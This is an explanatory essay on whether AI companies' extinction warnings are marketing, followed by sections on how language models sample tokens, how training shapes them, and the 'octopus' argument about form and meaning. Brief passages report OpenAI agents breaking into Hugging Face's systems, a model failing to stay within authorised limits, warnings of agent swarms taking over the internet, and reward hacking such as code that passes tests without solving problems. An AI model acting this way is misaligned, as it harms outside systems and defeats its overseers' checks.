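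Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the warnings are meant to prevent binding regulation. He starts with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives are doing something new by emphasising enormous harms that might come later, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

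Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied a real danger, and with the nuclear industry, which he says also played down the risk of catastrophe. If companies with dangerous products usually deny the danger, a company that announces one is behaving unusually. That could be a sign that the danger is invented or, equally, that the people in charge are frightened, and two industries are too small a sample to tell which.

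The accounts predict different lobbying. If Sacks and LeCun are right, the companies that warn should support strict, binding laws, especially laws that burden small rivals. If Kayser-Bril is right, the companies should oppose binding laws, especially on present harms, and welcome voluntary rules.

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, as the first account predicts. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, which fits the second account. Kayser-Bril adds that European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn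 up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

The outcome only partly fits his account. The Act gained binding duties for the largest models, which a strategy for avoiding regulation should have prevented. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, which address present harms, until December 2027 or later. He would expect this delay, although officials also blamed it on unfinished technical standards.

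**California's SB 1047**, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. In a December 2024 article for The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta fought the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the first account. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported the bill. Even the support from Anthropic and Musk is weak evidence of an attempt to exclude small rivals, because few small rivals spend $100 million on training a model.

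Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned of extinction, but they responded differently to recent state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law due to take effect in January 2027. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

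**National rules and the White House accord.** Reuters reported that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. This fits either account, because a national law might raise costs for smaller firms or replace stricter state laws, depending on its text. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, so it fits Kayser-Bril's account well. But Trump had just rejected guardrails on AI, so companies that wanted binding federal rules could not have got them from him that month. Meta and Nvidia also signed, so a company evidently didn't need to warn of extinction to get voluntary rules.

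Over the whole record, OpenAI looks more like the company Kayser-Bril describes, and Anthropic somewhat more like the one Sacks describes. Neither account fits the industry as a whole. The columnist Michael Hiltzik offers a way to combine them. A blurb for one of his earlier columns, included in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), describes the regulation that big AI firms propose as tantamount to self-regulation. On this view, companies would support mandatory rules as long as the rules were weak. This is plausible, but hard to test unless critics say in advance which rules count as weak.

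Warning of extinction also carries political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company telling investors to expect "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views. *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Axios, reports that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. Anthropic's worst dispute with the government arose from limits on the use of its products rather than from its warnings. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

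### Cover for present harms

Kayser-Bril alleges that warning of extinction lets a company accused of enabling fraud or discrimination change the subject. His evidence is mainly the order of events, including von der Leyen's speech. He doubts that executives met in secret to agree on the plan, and thinks they noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

He also points out that Musk and other executives signed the pause letter of March 2023 and none of them paused. This is a fair criticism of Musk, who founded an AI company that same year. But it doesn't apply to Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who never signed the letter.

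The prospectus offers limited evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out discussion of other risks. Alongside existential risks, Anthropic lists phishing, misinformation, harm to users at risk of suicide and the vulnerability of children who get round its age limit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document focuses on what could go wrong for shareholders and covers little of the risk to everyone else. That is a reasonable complaint about prospectuses, which exist to inform shareholders, but it isn't specific to extinction.

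### Recruits

Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can work almost anywhere, so a company that offers them a part in saving the world has something to offer besides salary. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who had worried about the danger for years. Of the ways a company might gain from extinction warnings, recruitment may have the most convincing mechanism, though direct evidence that warnings still help with hiring is thin. Lovely thought in 2024 that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract engineers, if they ever had.

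A company that recruits people who are afraid of its product risks having them leave and explain why. Coxon did this seven weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter that named human extinction among the risks and asked for the right to criticise their employers in public. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. An employee who gives up shares to issue a warning resembles the researcher in the worked example much more than the executive.

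### What the executives said

If extinction warnings helped the technology industry, its richest companies should have issued many of them. In his article, Lovely tests this by collecting their leaders' public statements. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence.

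The other companies' leaders mostly dismissed the idea of extinction or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, thought AI was more likely to save us than destroy us, and Amazon's chief executive wrote to shareholders about the benefits without mentioning extinction. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question on television. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might do harm.

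Exceptions include Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai, who told an interviewer that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Lovely gathered quotations rather than surveying a sample, and public remarks may differ from private beliefs. Still, the pattern is clear enough to rule out the idea that large technology companies as a group promoted the fear. It does not rule out the narrower charge against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had much less to sell when they started warning.

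Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a doomer. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but says both men may simply have changed their minds.

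A reader replied that Altman's record is what one would expect if he had exaggerated the danger while he needed support and stopped once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened at least once, although he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. Altman is the critics' strongest example, but his record also implies that by 2024 warnings had become a burden to a company selling AI. Critics who use his record to explain the early warnings therefore can't easily explain later ones the same way.

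The later warnings came in September 2026. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the 12th. "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He also warned that month that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed about the pace, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Huang did not join them. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

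So the division that Lovely found in 2024 had survived, except that Altman and Amodei had resumed their earlier warnings. One could suspect them of wanting an agreed slowdown because it would protect their lead. Musk has mixed interests too, because he develops a rival model and his company SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing.

### Pauses and spending

OpenAI has also accepted delays to its work. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In late September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did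 not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Delaying a model can cost an AI company revenue. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and OpenAI competes for the same customers. After the prospectus appeared, thezvi wrote that Anthropic clearly had the best product for the time being. A company that was only pretending to worry would have had a strong financial reason to release the model.

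Critics can read the pauses differently. A firm whose software has just broken into another company has to stop and find out why, whatever it believes about extinction, and OpenAI was also facing a Senate inquiry. The first pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it resumed the large training run. Announcing the pauses may also have been good publicity.

The publicity seems too small a benefit to justify cancelling a release, but the rest of this reading is fair. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing control of particular systems, but much weaker evidence of what it believes about extinction.

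Anthropic's spending commitments, however, give it a strong reason not to stop developing AI. While Amodei was asking for a slower pace, his company was preparing to raise $107.3 billion through a share offering and a private placement. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. It has also signed computing contracts that Hiltzik puts at roughly $500 billion, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the machines.

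Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. New shareholders therefore can't force the company to go faster, and any decision to abandon caution would be the founders'.

None of this proves that Amodei is insincere. He may want to build the technology before less careful people do, as Coxon said of his colleagues. But we would expect the same actions from someone who just wants to win, so they do little to make his testimony more credible.

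### People who don't sell AI

Better testimony would come from people who understand the technology and don't profit from it. Lovely recommends Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural networks who stayed at a university while many of his colleagues joined large companies. In 2023 Bengio became one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year so he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within three decades.

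Neither Bengio nor Hinton depends on chatbot sales, but both have other interests. Bengio now runs a non-profit that develops safer AI and depends on donors who share his concern, and warnings have brought both men public attention. A critic could say something similar about the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models. Its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. These incentives seem weaker than an AI executive's. Eminent researchers also disagree about the danger. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks the fear is misplaced.

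With a survey, readers don't have to choose which famous scientist to believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. When respondents were asked about such an outcome in terms of humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

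These numbers are hard to explain as marketing. Most respondents had no company to promote and answered anonymously, and about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who worry may have been more willing to answer. The median also doubled after a change in wording, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. And publishing research on AI doesn't make someone an expert on extinction.

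A forecasting tournament produced lower figures. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 80 specialists in various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, to debate one another and revise their estimates. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters have the better record on events a few months or years away, but no forecaster has been tested on extinctions. The institute that ran the tournament has since said that experts are underestimating how fast AI improves.

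The outsiders' estimates range from well under 1 per cent to Hinton's 20 per cent. Most outsiders take the danger more seriously than one would expect if companies had made it up, but less seriously than Coxon does. The answers from 2,778 researchers cannot be treated as independent pieces of evidence, because many of the researchers have read the same few books and followed the same public argument, in which the companies have been prominent.

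## How a language model produces text and where chance enters

The critics argue that a language model only reproduces the statistical patterns of its training text. Some also describe it as a device that picks words at random, as Hanna and Bender did when they compared language models to Magic 8 Balls. Surveys of researchers can't settle how much of this is right, which depends on how a model produces a single word.

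### From text to scores

A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The network represents each token in the text so far as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in many layers. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with the text "refund order please". Attention computes a weighted average for the position of "please", with 44 per cent of the weight on "order", 31 per cent on "refund" and 25 per cent on "please" itself. The last position can therefore carry information about the whole request.

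The network then compares the list for the last position with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score. No step so far is random, so the same text, network and arithmetic always give the same scores.

### From scores to a word

Scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

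pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every number positive. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by 64.7 gives the middle column of this table.

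| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| table | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| floor | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The scores are the same in every column. Temperature only changes how strongly the differences between them affect the probabilities. "Stove" scores two points higher than "table", which makes it about 7 times as likely at temperature 1, 55 times as likely at 0.5 and less than 3 times as likely at 2.

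To sample a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it picks "stove" if the number is below 0.84, "table" if it is between 0.84 and 0.96, and "floor" if it is higher. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new scores, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Many systems also discard the least likely candidates before each draw.

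The numbers used for this draw usually come from an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, or seed, so the draw isn't strictly random. Running the same model again with the same seed under the same conditions produces identical text.

### Taking the draw away

Software can also skip the draw and always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. It usually does this when a user sets the temperature to zero, because the formula can't divide by zero. In the example, greedy decoding would always pick "stove".

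Models that companies host for many users can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

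The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result slightly. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may change too. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slows the model down, which may be why it isn't standard. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix.

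Changing the batch doesn't always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt in five different batches. Only one reply differed from the others, starting at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy answers also varied with the type and number of processors, and that more precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

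Two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model made a random choice, because the second user may have asked when the servers were busier.

### What chance decides

People who call a language model a random-sampling system may mean that chance picks its output, that its output is arbitrary, or that its probabilities only copy word frequencies. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

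The output depends on chance when sampling is on, but not when the same model runs greedily. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it is imprecise to call such models inherently stochastic, meaning governed by chance.

Even with sampling on, chance often has little effect because one token has nearly all the probability. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, work through problems from a mathematics competition at temperature 1, and measured the uncertainty, or entropy, at more than a million token positions. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens split it equally. It was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, which means that the top token had more than 99.8 per cent of the probability, and above 0.672 at only a fifth.

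The most uncertain positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which set the direction of an argument. Word endings and pieces of formulas were nearly certain. A draw at an uncertain position can therefore change the direction of the whole solution, though most draws change nothing. Mathematics is more constrained than most writing, so chance presumably plays a larger part in a poem.

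A chess program might calculate which move is best and choose at random between equally good moves. You might never play the same game against it twice, but it would still beat you because it calculates moves well, not because it breaks ties at random. Chance has a larger role in a language model, because sampling sometimes picks a token with a lower score. In the kettle example, this happens about 16 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The model is more like a chess program that occasionally plays its second choice, but the strength of its play still depends on how it ranks the moves.

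### Whether the output is arbitrary

A language model computes new probabilities for each prompt, and changing one word of the question can change them completely. Its output is therefore not arbitrary in the way that a die roll or a Magic 8 Ball's answer is, since those have nothing to do with the question.

Language models are bad at picking numbers at random. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that various open models assign to each number when someone asks for a random one. In all 15 models that he could compare before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, the probabilities were further from an even spread afterwards. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, with the reply already started as "Answer:", one Google model gave 17 a probability that rounded to 1.000. Because Ansari calculated the probabilities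 instead of counting sampled replies, he could tell that the preference came from the model rather than from the random draw.

The choice of 17 over 16 is arbitrary in the sense that there is no good reason for it, but unlike the roll of a die, it is almost perfectly predictable.

Longer answers also vary less than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models to a set of open-ended prompts. If every model had answered in its own distinctive way, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt would all have come from one model. On average they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though they found that some remained after they allowed for that. Their objection weakens the original paper's warning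 about human creativity, but it doesn't support the view that the output is arbitrary, since similarity that comes from a shared prompt isn't arbitrary. This doesn't settle whether responding to a prompt involves any grasp of its meaning.

### Whether the probabilities copy word frequencies

The simplest statistical model of language is a table of how often each word follows every other word in a large collection of text. A program draws the next word according to those counts. It would continue the kettle sentence with whatever usually follows "the", because it uses only the previous word and not the earlier mention of the kettle.

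Counting longer phrases helps, and *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes models that do this, called n-gram models, as the simplest class of language model. But Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Almost none of these has ever appeared in any text, so a table would have no counts to use. A neural network can still assign probabilities after a passage nobody has written, because it learned general features of text instead of storing a count for each phrase.

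The critics are still partly right about frequencies, because much of a model's ordinary prediction is what careful counting would produce. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built sets of rules from phrase counts in the training text and compared their predictions with those of neural language models. The top predictions agreed in 79 per cent of cases on a collection of very simple stories and in 68 per cent on Wikipedia. The models' other top predictions matched none of the rules. The comparison used the best rule for each token (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025), so the agreement shows that some counting rule fits most predictions, not that one table could replace the network.

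### What training does to the probabilities

A network starts with random parameters and produces nonsense. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the goal is to imitate an enormous body of text, and the network practices by predicting each next token. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next in the text. In the kettle example at temperature 1, the penalty is 0.17 if the next word was "stove" and 2.17 if it was "table". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

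Olmo 3 is a model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its pretraining used 6 trillion tokens, and a second round on selected text used 100 billion. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but isn't a very good assistant. One version of Olmo 3 then learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning that two other models had written. This step still trains the model to imitate text, but the text is a set of chosen examples rather than text in general.

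The next stage uses preferences. In the original method, people compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher marks from that network. Companies now often use models instead of people as judges. For its model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of answers, using one of its own models as the judge (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A known weakness of this approach is that a model may learn to get higher marks without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw signs of this when it used preference rewards for too long, so it limited them to the last 400 steps of training.

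Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable tasks, including mathematics with known answers, programs that must pass tests, formal proofs and games. A model can still exploit a weak check, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero almost entirely with this method. It started with a base model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. For each problem, the model produced 16 answers by sampling, and software marked them, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Training then made the answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on the answer's mark minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's marks. If 4 of the 16 answers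 were right, and only correctness counted, each right answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Without random sampling, all 16 answers would be the same and there would be nothing to compare.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps or attempts at another approach. DeepSeek had asked the model to reason before answering but had not specified what the reasoning should contain.

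### What still comes from the corpus

Pretraining makes a token more likely because it appeared in the text, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely because it was part of an answer that received a reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a common internet mistake rare in the model's output, or make a solution that nobody has written down the most probable one. The claim that a model only reproduces the regularities of its training text describes the aim of pretraining fairly well, but it doesn't fit models that have gone through the later stages of training.

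Nevertheless, the later stages build on pretraining, which provides the model's command of language and most of its factual knowledge, and may also provide its methods of reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on checkable tasks, giving both many attempts at each problem. The base models could already produce all the lines of reasoning that the trained versions used, and they solved some problems that the trained versions no longer could. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. About 87 per cent of the positions where the trained model was most uncertain were also among the most uncertain for the base model.

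This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the model had already learned from the corpus. But allowing many attempts makes a base model look more capable than it would be in use. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Someone who needs the answer and can't check it would much prefer a model that is right four times out of five.

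Later work also suggests that the limit isn't fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements over several base models even when each had 256 attempts. Its method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems the model can barely solve or can't solve, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Because the guidance introduces new patterns of reasoning, the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

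A model trained with rewards still generates patterns, though different ones. But if those patterns include correct solutions to new problems, we learn little about what the model can't do by calling them patterns.

### From written reasoning to action

Each token a model produces becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. When a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, it can use them much as a person uses scratch paper. For example, it might multiply two numbers, write down the result and use it a hundred tokens later. The basic procedure is the same, with more steps between the question and the answer, and training can reward the steps that help.

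A language model needs a second program to use tools. Developers write a prompt that describes the available tools, such as web search or code execution, and how to write a command for each. When the model's output contains such a command, the second program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the text, perhaps with another command.

A language model run in a loop like this is an agent, because its output triggers actions whose results shape its next output. The definition doesn't require consciousness, a will, or any particular capacity to do harm or good. That capacity depends on the model's abilities and on the tools and permissions it has.

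A different draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-service agent with four possible next steps after a request for a refund. At temperature 1, it has a 64 per cent chance of looking up the order, 20 per cent of passing the case to a human, 14 per cent of asking a question and 2 per cent of refusing. A single draw could determine whether the customer gets an answer from software or waits for a member of staff.

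Setting the temperature to zero would remove that random draw, but the agent could still behave differently from one day to the next because a database had changed or a website was down. A temperature of zero would not make the agent safe either, because if the most probable next command is harmful, greedy decoding selects it every time.

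## The argument that language models have form without meaning

A network could predict the next word very well without understanding any of the words. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no language model understands the words it predicts, and that no amount of extra text would change this. Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the debate, it won the award for best thematic paper at the field's main conference in 2020.

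### Form, meaning and understanding

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything about language that one can observe, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to convey or bring about by speaking. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent that someone can use it for. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.

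An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it. The conventional meaning of "It's cold in here" concerns the temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window. The listener works this out from what she knows about the speaker and the room. Bender and Koller think conventional meaning is also connected to things outside language, because there has to be some way to test it for truth.

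Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to discover that connection.
3. A language model learns only from form.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises for a model of any size. But Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. This definition makes the third premise true by definition and leaves open whether ChatGPT is a language model in their sense.

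### The octopus

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. But if it were shown a row of objects, it couldn't tell which one the word "coconut" refers to, because it has never seen any of the things the messages are about.

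One day the octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk, because those messages are mostly social and only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help. Bender and Koller write that if the bear hadn't eaten A first, she would have discovered the deception.

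They want the story to show that learning how people use words in messages is different from knowing what the words are about. They also want it to show how much A contributed, since the reply about the catapult made sense to her because she assumed someone had meant it.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot in 2026 would do better, because its training text contains plenty of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had read only two people's messages. The bear scene conflates the claim that the octopus doesn't know what a bear is with the claim that its ignorance must eventually show in what it writes. Bender and Koller defend the second claim by arguing that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising isn't the only alternative to understanding,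 because a neural network can also respond to sentences that nobody has written before. The story doesn't explain why this ability must break down in a system that has never seen a bear.

Bender and Koller make their point about training data more clearly with a smaller thought experiment. A model is trained on all the valid Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without being shown what any program does. It is then asked to run one. They admit that this test would be ridiculous, and say this is because the training data lacked what the model needed.

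Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller agreed but replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. William Merrill and colleagues studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They proved that statements like those in unit tests are enough to work out which expressions have the same meaning in simple languages where an expression always has the same value. When the value can change with context, this can be impossible for any algorithm. Text can therefore carry some information about meaning without carrying all of it.

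Bender and Koller also cite research finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a screen. These findings are good evidence about how people learn but weaker evidence about machines, which learn from far more words than any child hears.

### Searle's Chinese room

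The philosopher John Searle published a similar-looking thought experiment in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. The answers are so good that people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Bender and Koller discuss Searle, but their claim is narrower and easier to test. They argue that language models can't learn meaning from text alone, but allow that a system might acquire some meaning if its text came with information about the world. Searle didn't think that would help. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera, he replied that the camera would just send more symbols into the room.

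Searle assumes that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, while Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a test that is sensitive enough. A text-only model that passed every such test would therefore be evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction, but not against Searle's argument.

### What the parrots paper added

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopted the claim that language models have access only to form. They defined a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data.

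"Haphazardly" is the weakest word in this definition, because the words a language model produces depend closely on the prompt. The rest of the definition, that the parrot makes no reference to meaning, relies on the argument from 2020. The paper goes further and states that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a better reason to think the system lacks communicative intent than to think it lacks a world model. A system might learn how things are arranged without wanting to tell anyone about them, and researchers can look for such knowledge inside a network.

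The paper's account of the reader is more persuasive. In a conversation, people keep track of what the other person knows and intends. When they read a stranger's writing, they build a rough picture of the author to interpret the words. They do this with text from a machine too, so they see a mind behind it. The paper reproduces GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The answer is a long, confident career history that reads as if someone had researched it.

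Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the effect back to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In El Español, Bender adds that companies now strengthen the illusion on purpose by making chatbots write "I" and by showing the moving dots that normally mean someone is typing. These examples are a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of a mind, but they aren't evidence that language models lack understanding, because people would read the text the same way if the models did understand it.

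Bender and colleagues then list the harms they expect:

- Models absorb prejudice from the internet and repeat it, sometimes subtly, as when a text treats women doctors as exceptions.
- Extremists can fill a message board with synthetic supporters, so that a recruit thinks he is among many like-minded people.
- Attackers can extract personal information that was in the training data.
- Fluent translations hide mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew.
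- Training uses a lot of energy. One procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
- Researchers spend their time beating language tests instead of working on systems that capture meaning.

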